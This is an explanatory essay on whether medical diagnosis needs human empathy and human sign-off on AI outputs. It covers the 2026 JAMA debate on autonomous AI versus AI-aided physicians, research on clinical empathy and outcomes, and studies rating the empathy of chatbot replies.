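# Human empathy, demonstrated competence and the human in the loop in medical diagnosis

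## The question and the people who disagree about it

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease or condition explains a person's symptoms. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades, usually with one narrow task such as reading a heart tracing. Large language models, programs that learn language patterns from vast amounts of text and generate answers to questions, can do far more of this work. They can question a patient, propose diagnoses and recommend tests, and in many published comparisons they match or beat physicians.

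The two questions are whether a diagnosis needs a human who can empathize with the patient, and whether a human must still approve the machine's answer once measurements show that the machine is safer. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, Kolata quotes a Dr. Chen, who said that he and many of his colleagues now have to ask when to get out of the way and let a computer take over.

### From the first complaint to the news

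A man of sixty sees a clinician about a cough he has had for two months. She begins with the history: when the cough started, whether he smokes, whether he has lost weight, what he fears it might be. Then she examines him, listening to his chest and feeling his neck for swollen glands. She orders tests, such as a chest X-ray and a blood count. A radiologist, whom the man will probably never meet, interprets the X-ray and reports a shadow in the right lung. The clinician now has a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, and she narrows it, perhaps with a biopsy, until she can name the disease. Finally, she tells him. The steps rarely happen in such a neat order. After reading the report, she may go back to ask about his old job in a shipyard, and his answer may lead her to order another scan.

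Software can do one of these steps or nearly all of them. MIRA, a system from TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, takes the patient's history, orders laboratory tests and imaging, interprets the results, lists possible diagnoses and writes a treatment plan, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. It does this in a simulated hospital where a second AI agent plays the patient.

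The phrase "human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which step the human controls. A hospital could require a physician to sign the final diagnosis but let software choose the questions, so the physician would approve a conclusion based on a history she didn't take. It could have a radiologist check every image but have no one check whether the patient needed a different one. A clinician who only tells the patient the diagnosis becomes involved after it has been made.

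For a given step, arrangements differ in how much control the clinician has. A *human in the loop* must approve or change each AI output before it affects the patient. For example, software marks a spot on a mammogram, but no letter goes out until a radiologist has signed the report. A *human on the loop* monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each case. A physician might watch forty AI consultations on a screen and take over when one patient mentions chest pain. "Human oversight" can mean either of these arrangements. *Autonomous diagnosis* means that an AI output takes effect without a clinician approving that case, as when a camera photographs the back of a diabetic patient's eye and the software by itself refers her to a specialist or sends her home. By these definitions, a system with a human on the loop diagnoses autonomously whenever that human does not step in.

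Two numbers measure how well any of these arrangements performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom a test or diagnostician correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Suppose 1,000 people come for lung screening and 100 of them have cancer. A system that flags 90 of the 100 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it clears 810 of the other 900, its specificity is also 90%. It has missed 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 healthy people, so half of the 180 people it flagged have no cancer. The claim that an AI is "more accurate" than a doctor can rest on either number, and raising one may lower the other.

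Empathy also comes in two kinds. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what another person thinks and feels, as when the physician realises that the man with the cough keeps joking because the X-ray frightens him. *Affective empathy* is feeling something in response to what another person feels, as when his fear makes her sad. A clinician can have either without the other, and the patient can only infer them from her words and manner. According to the summary of KevinMD's podcast with Robert Wachter, *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks AI is the first technology to replicate what doctors thought only they could do, including "demonstrating empathy". The distinction matters here because a system can demonstrate empathy, in the sense of producing the right words, whether or not it feels anything.

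### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for keeping human doctors in diagnosis often combine three claims: that good diagnosis needs empathy, that the empathy must be human, and that a human must approve the AI's output. The claims are independent, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from treating support for one as support for the others.

The claim that good diagnosis needs empathy is about accuracy, because a patient who feels understood may mention a symptom he had meant to hide, such as coughing up blood. Someone can believe this and still think that a well-built chatbot could get the same admission from him, and that its diagnosis could then take effect without a doctor's signature.

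Someone can insist that empathy come from a human without claiming that it makes diagnosis more accurate. They might think that a hospital owes a man with lung cancer another person's sympathy, but that sympathy did nothing to find the tumour. On that view, a nurse should sit with him, and software may read his scan without anyone approving the reading.

People who want a human to approve diagnoses are concerned about error and authority. A pathologist who signs a biopsy report fully meets their demand, though she has seen only the patient's slide and case number and may feel nothing for him. Someone can therefore require her signature while denying that empathy has any part in diagnosis.

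Kao (2025) writes in *What Makes a Good Physician?* that patients expect physicians to have skill and judgment and to comfort them with compassion and empathy. Because one person ordinarily has to meet both expectations, it is easy to assume that the two must go together.

### The dispute of August 2026

On August 17, 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by four people. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist.

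They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians alone, or than physicians and AI together (hybrid care), at five cognitive tasks:

- eliciting medically relevant information
- establishing a differential diagnosis
- specifying diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

The first three belong to diagnosis. Neither the physical examination nor telling the patient appears as a task of its own.

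They cite studies published since January 2024 in which, they write, generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at all five tasks. They add that, in medicine and other fields, when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. A physician "in (or on) the loop" would then probably make results worse. Emanuel explained why in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He said that doctors who correct a system that is nearly always right can introduce errors, and that the better the system gets, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake.

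This argument has a gap, because the pattern about hybrids holds only where AI is consistently better than physicians, and a system that rivals them is not yet consistently better. Emanuel and colleagues fill the gap by predicting that AI will keep improving while physicians who rely on it lose their skills (deskilling). They describe medicine as still approaching the point of transition. They also treat "in" and "on" the loop alike, although a physician "on" the loop, who seldom intervenes, has fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

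They forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real-world use in "some, maybe many, workflows" by 2030. But Emanuel told Southwick that widespread adoption has to wait for answers on regulation, liability and payment, and that none of these is in place. His September op-ed with Baker-Butler, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026), kept the same date and limited scope.

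The four acknowledge several caveats, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Most of the evidence comes from simulated consultations, and a few recent studies still found physicians level with AI or ahead of it, for example in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat. Models remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests, where researchers deliberately try to make them fail. Many cognitive tasks are also tied to procedures, such as surgery and colonoscopy, that robots cannot yet perform on their own. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds an important exception for diagnosis. The four accept that radiology works best with human and AI together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

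Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, objected that the studies did not test real-world medicine and that the argument therefore "remains unproven". Emanuel largely agrees that live studies are scarce, but blames the lack of rules for liability, regulation and payment. The two problems could reinforce each other, because regulators may want live evidence before they write rules for autonomous care, and hospitals may want the rules before they collect the evidence.

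Two of the four have an obvious financial stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, which his son runs. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile column in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a growth equity firm with health-care holdings. It also says that JAMA's press release described an opinion essay as a "peer-reviewed study". Khosla's co-authored essay *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* discloses his investment in a start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants, and then calls for experiments with "models that put AI in control".

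None of this refutes the JAMA essay, but it is a reason to look at which studies the essay set aside. epocrates mentions one, a pooled analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI. The essay dismissed it because 80 of the 83 had used older versions of ChatGPT. That seems defensible, since an old model's results are weak evidence about a new one, though a less committed group might have given the analysis more space.

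### The professional bodies and Robert Wachter

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist physicians. The AMA objects to AI replacing physicians, but it can hardly oppose the tools themselves, since 81% of physicians in its own March 2026 survey said they use AI in their work. Two days after the essay came out, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported on a framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society. The two organizations write that individual tasks will change while physicians' enduring responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology, stay "remarkably stable".

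John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that currently "physicians have to be in the loop", and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. On LinkedIn he conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks". These replies make different claims. The chest-pain example is about what patients want, and the point about human connection is about where empathy comes from. Neither is relevant to whether diagnoses are more often correct when a physician approves them.

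Whyte also objects to the evidence. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he points out that many of the studies are unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years. To some extent, then, they are describing different years, 2026 for Whyte and 2030 for Emanuel.

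The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for internal medicine, wants AI to "complement and not supplant" clinicians' own reasoning and decisions, according to a position statement quoted in Medical Economics. The quoted sentence does not mention empathy, and the ACP could say the same of a system with a flawless bedside manner. Of the three positions, this one comes closest to a pure demand for human control of the decision. It is also the hardest to defend if human control turns out to lower accuracy, unless the ACP justifies it on other grounds, such as responsibility for the outcome.

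Wachter's view is much closer to Emanuel's than the headlines suggested. The manuscript of Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* prompted Emanuel to think about the subject. TecnoAndroid reports that Emanuel had until then dismissed Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035. In the book, Wachter expects the best care to come from physicians with AI, and calls care by AI alone medicine's "economy class". He nonetheless accepts a limited form of the essay's main premise, that AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform humans in diagnosis and management, and that doctors who intervene "may sometimes get in the way".

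His first reservation was that patients usually do not know which details matter, so someone has to draw them out. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that AI already does this better than physicians, and Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, grants that AI will eventually be able to build an accurate summary from a messy real case. He still finds their argument "too techno-optimistic". He thinks it leaves out the many things physicians bring to a consultation beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment, which patients will probably still value however good AI becomes.

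He illustrates this with the "doorman fallacy". Automatic doors have not replaced doormen in luxury buildings, because doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. In medicine, he has in mind tasks such as conveying a grave prognosis and guiding someone towards the right choice. Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the analogy wonderful but reject it. They write that keeping a doorman kills nobody, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year and keeping them in the loop would do more harm than good.

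The reply is strong against physicians who overrule a better diagnosis, but it does not address the parcels. Emanuel himself told Southwick that empathy and connecting with patients are becoming more important and that medical schools should emphasize them more. A hospital could keep the physician to explain the prognosis to the man with the cough and help him choose a treatment, while taking away her power to overrule the reading of his scan.

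## What empathy contributes to a diagnosis

According to much of the writing on clinical empathy, it matters while the physician is taking the history, when the patient decides what to mention and the physician decides what to ask next. If that is right, a physician who comes in only to explain the result is too late for her empathy to contribute to the diagnosis. Keeping her for the conversation but no longer having her read the scan makes sense only if her empathy matters after the diagnosis rather than before it.

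### How feeling understood could change the answer

A clinician's empathy could improve a diagnosis by getting the patient to disclose more, or by helping the clinician notice what does not fit and ask a better follow-up question. After the diagnosis, it could also help the patient trust the answer and act on it.

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) describes a patient who says, with obvious anxiety, that her headache "just kept coming back". She goes on if she senses that the physician has registered how much this matters to her, and otherwise keeps the rest to herself. The paper also gives an example of a difference that a physician could miss. One woman becomes physically exhausted, cannot work for a while and then grows depressed. Another feels exhausted every morning when she thinks about the depressing parts of her life, and then loses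 the will to work. A hurried note of either visit might read "tired, low mood", although the first history points more towards a physical illness and the second towards depression.

Trust matters mostly after the diagnosis. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations, and Montemayor and colleagues call trust in the physician the biggest predictor of whether they do. Trust can also affect the diagnosis itself. A patient who distrusts his doctor may skip a biopsy that would have settled the question. If he stops taking his tablets without telling her, she may conclude that they failed and that her diagnosis was wrong. But trust helps only when the diagnosis is right, since a patient who trusts a mistaken one will take the wrong medicine and see no reason for a second opinion.

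Some writers hold that clinicians owe patients understanding whether or not it makes diagnosis more accurate. *Empathy in patient care* starts from the patient's need to feel valued and understood, and calls for clinicians to show a genuine interest that validates the patient's suffering. No trial could refute this view. A surgeon who takes out a frightened girl's appendix without once speaking to her as a person has failed her in some way, even if she recovers on schedule.

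### Detached concern and Halpern's case against it

For much of the twentieth century, physicians aimed at "detached concern", which meant caring about patients out of duty while suppressing any emotional response to them. William Osler, whose teaching shaped modern medical training, thought that doctors had to stay physically calm at terrible sights to see into a patient's inner life. Defenders said that detachment kept doctors objective in hard diagnoses, steadied them during painful procedures and protected them from burnout. It was also practical, because medical schools can teach an intellectual skill more easily than a feeling.

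In *Between scientific capital and emotional capital*, a survey of Swedish medical students, many still recommended understanding patients' emotions while keeping a distance from them. One described switching empathy off as a coping strategy "that you learn as a doctor". The students nevertheless thought empathy was important for making a diagnosis.

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued against detachment for more than twenty years. Halpern (2003), in *What is Clinical Empathy?*, objected that leading medical educators had redefined empathy as a kind of detached cognition. She argued that emotional attunement helps physicians with the cognitive task itself, that of understanding what a patient feels. Halpern (2017) distinguishes four aspects of clinical empathy, which in practice overlap:

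- resonance, where the clinician feels a fainter version of the patient's emotion
- perspective-taking, where she sees the situation from the patient's point of view
- compassion, where she feels goodwill and wants to help
- "imagining how", where she pictures what the experience is like from the inside

Halpern's argument about attention depends mostly on resonance. When a friend tells you that her husband gave her a vacuum cleaner for Valentine's Day, you picture a very different scene, and ask different questions, depending on whether you hear delight or hurt in her voice. Halpern thinks the same thing happens in history-taking. A patient who cannot get out of bed might have depression, an underactive thyroid or cancer, and it helps to know whether the fatigue or the demoralization came first. The clinician's sense of the patient's mood guides what she imagines and therefore what she asks.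 A good question shows the patient that she is trying to understand, so he trusts her more and gives her more detail, which improves her next question. Her first guess can be wrong as long as she lets him correct it. Halpern recommends saying "Tell me what I'm missing" and warns against saying "I know how you feel".

Her evidence is strongest for the claim that empathy helps patients disclose more. Researchers who observed real consultations found that patients hint at the emotional parts of their history, often through gestures, before talking about them, and that they say more when the clinician responds to the hint. But the researchers did not assign clinicians to be more or less attuned, so the effect may partly run the other way, since a physician can more easily look attuned when the patient was going to talk anyway.

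In Halpern's main example, an oncologist senses that a young woman is worried about something besides her breast cancer, shows this by raising her eyebrows, and learns that the woman fears for her marriage. The oncologist later works out that the woman wants more treatment than she needs because she feels singled out by fate. This understanding is valuable and changes which treatment the woman chooses, but it does not change the diagnosis, which the oncologist already had.

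The example also leaves unclear how much the oncologist needed to *feel*. The patient saw a pair of raised eyebrows. A colleague who understood the hint and raised her eyebrows without feeling worried might also have heard about the marriage. Halpern would answer that a colleague who felt no worry would have been less likely to understand the hint. That is plausible, but counting what patients disclose cannot test it.

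### Deciding which possibilities to pursue

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a philosophical paper on medical AI, argues that empathy also contributes to the clinician's reasoning. It claims that empathy matters at two stages of diagnosis: "abduction", when the clinician decides which conditions could explain what the patient reports, and "prioritization", when she decides which of them to investigate or treat first. Probability alone cannot settle either decision. A doctor may rightly test for an unlikely disease before a likely one because missing it would be much worse. The paper argues that she has to understand what the patient has at stake to judge how much worse it would be.

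The paper illustrates this with software that predicts which cancer patients will die soon after starting chemotherapy. Even though a prediction of likely death seems to count against treatment, a patient who would otherwise die within six months may want the small chance of a much longer life, while another patient with the same scan may not.

This argument is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. Some harms are bad for practically everyone. A physician doesn't need to imagine a particular patient's inner life to know that she must not miss meningitis, and a committee can write that into a guideline. Patients differ more in how much testing they will accept and whether they want to know at all, but the clinician can ask them. The paper argues that she still needs empathy to recognise when to ask and to interpret the answer. It also concedes that empathy may not be necessary for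 "narrower predictive accuracy", and limits its claim to diagnoses that are useful for deciding what to do. This concession is important because most comparisons between AI and doctors measure that narrower accuracy.

### What the outcome studies measured

In randomized trials, patients of more empathic clinicians do slightly better, as they should if empathy improves care by any of these routes. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) pooled seven trials of empathic consultations and found an improvement of 0.18 standard deviations in pain, anxiety and satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). A standard deviation measures how widely patients' results spread around the average. If the results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.18 means that a random patient from the empathy group does better than a random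 patient from the comparison group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

*Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* re-examined the seven trials, which covered chronic pain, anxiety, distress among cancer patients, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction after primary care visits. Their results varied moderately. For most of these conditions, the trials measured how patients felt under care, so the results would not have shown whether a diagnosis was correct.

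*The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, applied a stricter test. It included only randomized trials that deliberately varied the relationship and measured either an objective outcome, such as blood pressure, or a validated score, such as pain. It excluded satisfaction and adherence as outcomes, as well as trials in which one group got longer visits, so extra time cannot explain the result. Across 13 trials, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (p = .02), or about 53% by the same bell-curve calculation. Individual trials ranged from −0.23, where patients did worse, to 0.66. "Relationship" also includes more than empathy. An earlier review from 2001, which *Healing in a Social Context* summarizes, found 25 trials, mostly of poor quality, and none varied emotional care by itself.

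Observational studies report much larger associations. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* compared patients who gave their general practitioner high empathy scores with those who gave low ones. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of feeling better able to cope with their illness were about six times as high among patients who gave high scores, both by telephone and face to face. Their odds of being satisfied were 20 times as high by telephone and 36 times as high face to face. However, the same patients rated both the doctor's empathy and their own results. Patients who leave a visit pleased will probably give higher ratings for everything, and calling a doctor empathic is partly a way of expressing satisfaction with her.

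Blood tests avoid that problem. Hojat, Louis and colleagues studied 891 people with diabetes and their 29 family physicians in *Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients* (2011). Blood sugar was well controlled in 56% of patients whose physicians had high empathy scores, compared with 40% of those whose physicians had low scores. The scores came from the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which *Clinical empathy* (Hojat, Maio and colleagues, 2023) describes as the most frequently used measure of its kind for health professionals. Physicians rate themselves on the scale, and Halpern warns that such self-reports may not reflect how physicians behave with patients.

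Sixteen percentage points is a large difference, but it is hard to know what caused it. Physicians who score high on empathy may also be more thorough, follow guidelines more closely or work in clinics with better nurses. Their patients may be richer or more committed to treatment, and patients who dislike a doctor can leave. With only 29 physicians, a few unusual ones could shift the result. The randomized trials deal with most of these problems, and their effects are far smaller. This suggests that confounding (a third factor that produces both the empathy scores and the good results) explains at least part of the observational difference.

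The evidence on trust is similar. Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, pooled 47 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between trust and health outcomes. The correlation was strongest for patients' reports of their own health and close to zero for objective measures, so these studies give little reason to think that trust improves the latter.

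The findings above concern outcomes after a diagnosis. They don't show whether empathic clinicians reach the correct diagnosis more often, though reviewers tend to assert this in passing. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* includes "better diagnostic accuracy" in a list of benefits, and *An Outpatient Cross-Sectional Study of Physicians' Empathy From the Patients' Perspective* makes a similar claim in its introduction. Neither gives a figure. None of the pooled trials above reports how many diagnoses were correct when checked against a reference standard (the result treated as the truth, such as a biopsy).

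A direct test of whether empathy improves diagnostic accuracy would not be hard to design. Researchers could train half of a group of physicians in empathic history-taking, send all of them actors with scripted illnesses, and count the correct diagnoses. Each actor would reveal one decisive fact only if the physician responded to a hint. Until someone reports such a trial with a clear result, the link between empathy and accuracy is an inference. Attuned clinicians probably get fuller histories, and fuller histories probably lead to better diagnoses, but empathy's effect on pain or satisfaction is not a measure of its effect on accuracy.

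### When another person makes it harder

Patients sometimes tell a machine what they would not tell a person. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), an animated character on a screen interviewed people for a health screening. Some participants believed a computer controlled the character, and others believed a human did. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing personal information and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers judged them more willing to disclose.

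This result fits poorly with the view that patients open up because another human being is feeling with them. It fits better with the view that a responsive listener helps, because the designers had built the character to seem supportive. Large language models are now good at seeming supportive. In the four studies that *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pools, replies with AI involvement scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy than physicians' own. The experiment measured willingness to talk, however, and more talk does not necessarily lead to a better diagnosis.

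Both bodies of evidence can be right, since patients withhold information for different reasons. A man who drinks a bottle of whisky a day knows that his drinking is relevant but is ashamed of it, so he may find it easier to tell a machine that cannot despise him. A woman with a recurring headache may not know whether her worry is worth a doctor's time, and she needs some sign that it is. Even among human doctors, warmth is not always best. A reserved teenager answering questions about sex or drugs may trust a neutral physician more, because neutrality suggests that the physician won't judge them.

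Feeling for a patient can also distort the clinician's judgement. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* discusses the objection that empathy is biased. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a critic of empathy, calls people "grotesquely partial to the near and dear". Even the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who defends empathy's role in morality, observes that people empathize more readily with those who resemble them or are present. A physician might therefore investigate a vague symptom further in a patient who reminds her of her sister than in one whose accent she finds hard to follow. She may also put off an unpleasant test that an elderly patient needs because she is fond of him.

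The paper responds by citing Immanuel Kant, who thought that sympathy should be cultivated and that people had a duty to seek out the poor and the sick rather than avoid them. On this view, a clinician should notice whom she tends to leave out and make an effort to include them. This is good advice, but patients get whatever empathy their clinicians actually have. Halpern accepts part of the criticism. She reports that medical students who became more distressed by patients' distress lost more of their cognitive empathy during training, and warns that physicians who are unaware of their own upset feelings may over-treat or under-treat. She recommends curiosity about the patient. She writes that even a doctor who has had breast cancer herself can miss what matters to another woman with the disease.

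One experiment measured diagnostic accuracy, though it concerned dislike rather than sympathy. For *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?*, Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues (2017) gave 63 family-medicine residents written cases in which the patient was either neutral or difficult. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for difficult ones. A clinician's emotional reaction can therefore change the diagnosis even when the medical facts stay the same. Defenders of detachment could cite this result, but Halpern could reply that the residents needed more curiosity about why the patient was behaving badly. The experiment does not establish which view is right.

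### A scan and a case of fatigue

The radiologist who reads the X-ray of the man with the cough never meets him, so she cannot hear what he might confide or see him joke to hide his fear. If she finds the shadow in his lung, it is because she knows what a normal lung looks like and is paying attention, and pitying him would not help her see it.

The radiologist does depend on someone else's conversation with the patient. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, notes that radiologists say they weigh many clinical factors and don't simply "look at pictures". If the referring clinician has learned about the patient's time at the shipyard, the clinician can mention asbestos on the request form, and the radiologist will look more closely at the lining of the lungs. Empathy may have helped the clinician get that fact from the patient, but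 the radiologist can use the written information without any feeling for him.

A forty-five-year-old woman, for example, might tell her physician that she has been exhausted for four months and is probably just getting old. The physician orders a blood count and a thyroid test, which require no empathy, and both come back normal. There is no image to interpret and no obvious next test, so nearly everything depends on what else she says. She might be sleeping badly because her husband has left, or drinking to get to sleep. She might be waking at night soaked in sweat, which she puts down to the menopause but which could point to an infection or a lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system). A standard checklist would catch the sweats if she answered it carefully, and she might admit the drinking more readily to a computer. But a checklist is poorly suited to the moment when she says "it's been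 a difficult year" and looks away, and the physician has to decide whether to follow up on that remark or go on to the next item. *Relationally competent attitudes and actions*, a review of research in general practice, makes the related point that a physician can hardly rehearse such responses, because a reply that is adequate in theory may be wrong for this patient.

Empathy could also mislead the physician here. Hearing about the husband gives her a sad and convincing explanation for the fatigue, and she may stop looking for a lymphoma. An attuned clinician may be more prone to this mistake if the story moves her. Trials in this area don't show how often it happens. *Communication interventions for medically unexplained symptom conditions in general practice* describes two trials in which pain had fallen significantly a year after doctors learned new ways of talking with such patients.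 That is a real benefit, but the pain scores could not show whether the doctors had missed a disease in any of these patients.

Trust also matters more in this patient's case than in the radiologist's reading, which is complete when the radiologist signs it. If nothing turns up, the sensible plan may be to wait six weeks and look again, and this works only if the patient comes back.

Cognitive empathy is part of competence in taking a history, choosing the next question when the tests are inconclusive, and agreeing on a plan that the patient will follow. A physician who hears "it's been a difficult year" and does not recognise an opening to ask more has missed a finding, much as if she had missed a heart murmur. It is much less certain that she must also feel something. Halpern gives a good account of how feeling could help, but the evidence fits nearly as well with a clinician who understands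 the patient and responds to him without sharing his emotion.

Reading an image, examining a biopsy slide and interpreting a blood test require no empathy, as long as whoever took the patient's history passed it on. Ordering tests requires some, because the choice depends mostly on medical knowledge but also on the patient's priorities.

Empathy also has some practical value when a doctor tells a patient the diagnosis. Montemayor and colleagues cite research in which cancer patients who sensed empathy from their physician coped better with the news and looked for treatment and support more actively. But the main reason for empathy here is that the patient is frightened and someone should care that he is. The radiologist owes the man with the cough a careful reading of his X-ray, but whoever tells him the result owes him understanding, even if it does nothing for his chances of survival.

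## Whether the empathy has to come from a human

A chatbot can tell a man, in words that sound kind, that the shadow on his X-ray is cancer. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether kind words are enough when nobody feels the kindness they express. Experiments cannot settle that question, though they can show how people respond to the words.

### How people rate a chatbot's replies

Ayers and colleagues published the first well-known comparison in 2023. They collected 195 questions that physicians had answered on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Clinicians rated both sets of replies without knowing who had written which. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations.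 The physicians were probably easy to beat, since they were volunteers writing to people they would never meet.

Most later studies have had similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. The review could pool data from 13 of the 15 studies, all of which used ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT's average lead was 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. This equates to a 73% chance that ChatGPT would seem more empathic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison.

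The results behind that average vary widely. ChatGPT led by more than two standard deviations in answering patients' complaints and trailed by about one in answering dermatology questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies used their own home-made measures of empathy, often a single question. The one study with a validated questionnaire compared ChatGPT with neurologists and found the smallest lead in the pool, 0.15 standard deviations. Clinicians wrote to their own patients with the records in front of them in only two studies. ChatGPT led by 0.48 standard deviations in one, and the dermatologists scored higher in the other. Two studies are too few to show that knowing the patient closes the gap, but their setting is closer to ordinary care than Reddit is.

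Hardly anyone has asked patients to rate the empathy of replies to their own questions. In all 15 studies, the raters were people who had not asked the questions, such as clinicians, students or other patients. In one of the studies, 64 patients gave ChatGPT-4's replies an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.70 for the physicians' replies. But in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, which concerned people with cancer, another panel of patients gave the physicians and the chatbot the same median score for empathy, although the physicians' scores ranged slightly higher.

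The raters also saw only text, so their scores did not reflect cues that a patient in a consulting room notices, such as whether the doctor nods, leans forward or keeps looking at the screen. Howcroft and colleagues suggest trying voice-enabled chatbots in telephone consultations, which make up 26% of appointments with British general practitioners.

Skill with words does not fully explain the professionals' low scores, because people trained to comfort others also score lower than AI. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI replies with human ones, including some by crisis responders, and rated the AI more compassionate even when they knew which replies it had written. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's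 *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that averaging may explain this. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guessed the weight of a cow in 1906, their errors largely cancelled out and the average came very close. Thornton thinks a language model does something similar with millions of people's attempts at consolation, so that the clumsy parts drop out.

Part of what raters reward as empathy may also be the few extra sentences that a busy physician leaves out. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had research assistants code 65 of the original pairs of replies without telling them that a chatbot was involved. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies scored 2.42 for seeming hurried and ChatGPT's scored 1.11. ChatGPT also offered more reassurance and acknowledged the patient's feelings more. In a study of questions about breast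 reconstruction, ChatGPT's lead over the professionals was no longer statistically significant when its replies were brief.

### When the words stay the same and the author changes

Ruben and colleagues also separated the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them. They asked 1,454 people in the United States to imagine that they were the patient and to rate one reply. Some read ChatGPT's reply and others a physician's, and in each case the researchers told some readers that a physician had written it and others that a chatbot had. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

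| Actual author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Believing that a machine was the author lowered the rating by about 0.3 points, while reading the physician's words instead of ChatGPT's lowered it by about 1 point. ChatGPT's words therefore still rated higher than the physician's when both were correctly attributed, at 3.30 versus 2.58.

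These figures call for some caution. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded more than a thousand, including those who misidentified the supposed author. Among the rest, readers who believed the author was a physician outnumbered the others two to one. If the exclusions removed more people from one group than the other, the groups may have differed in more than their beliefs about the author.

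*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Participants who thought a human had replied rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and less negative afterward, than those who thought an AI had. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Ratings of supposedly human replies also fell when participants suspected, without being prompted, that the human had used AI. A diagnostic system that shows it has understood a symptom and why it is frightening relies on cognitive empathy, which people seem to discount less when they know it comes from an AI.

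The machine's better wording made up for the loss among Ruben's and Ovsyannikova's readers. But Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their whole advantage once users learned that AI was involved.

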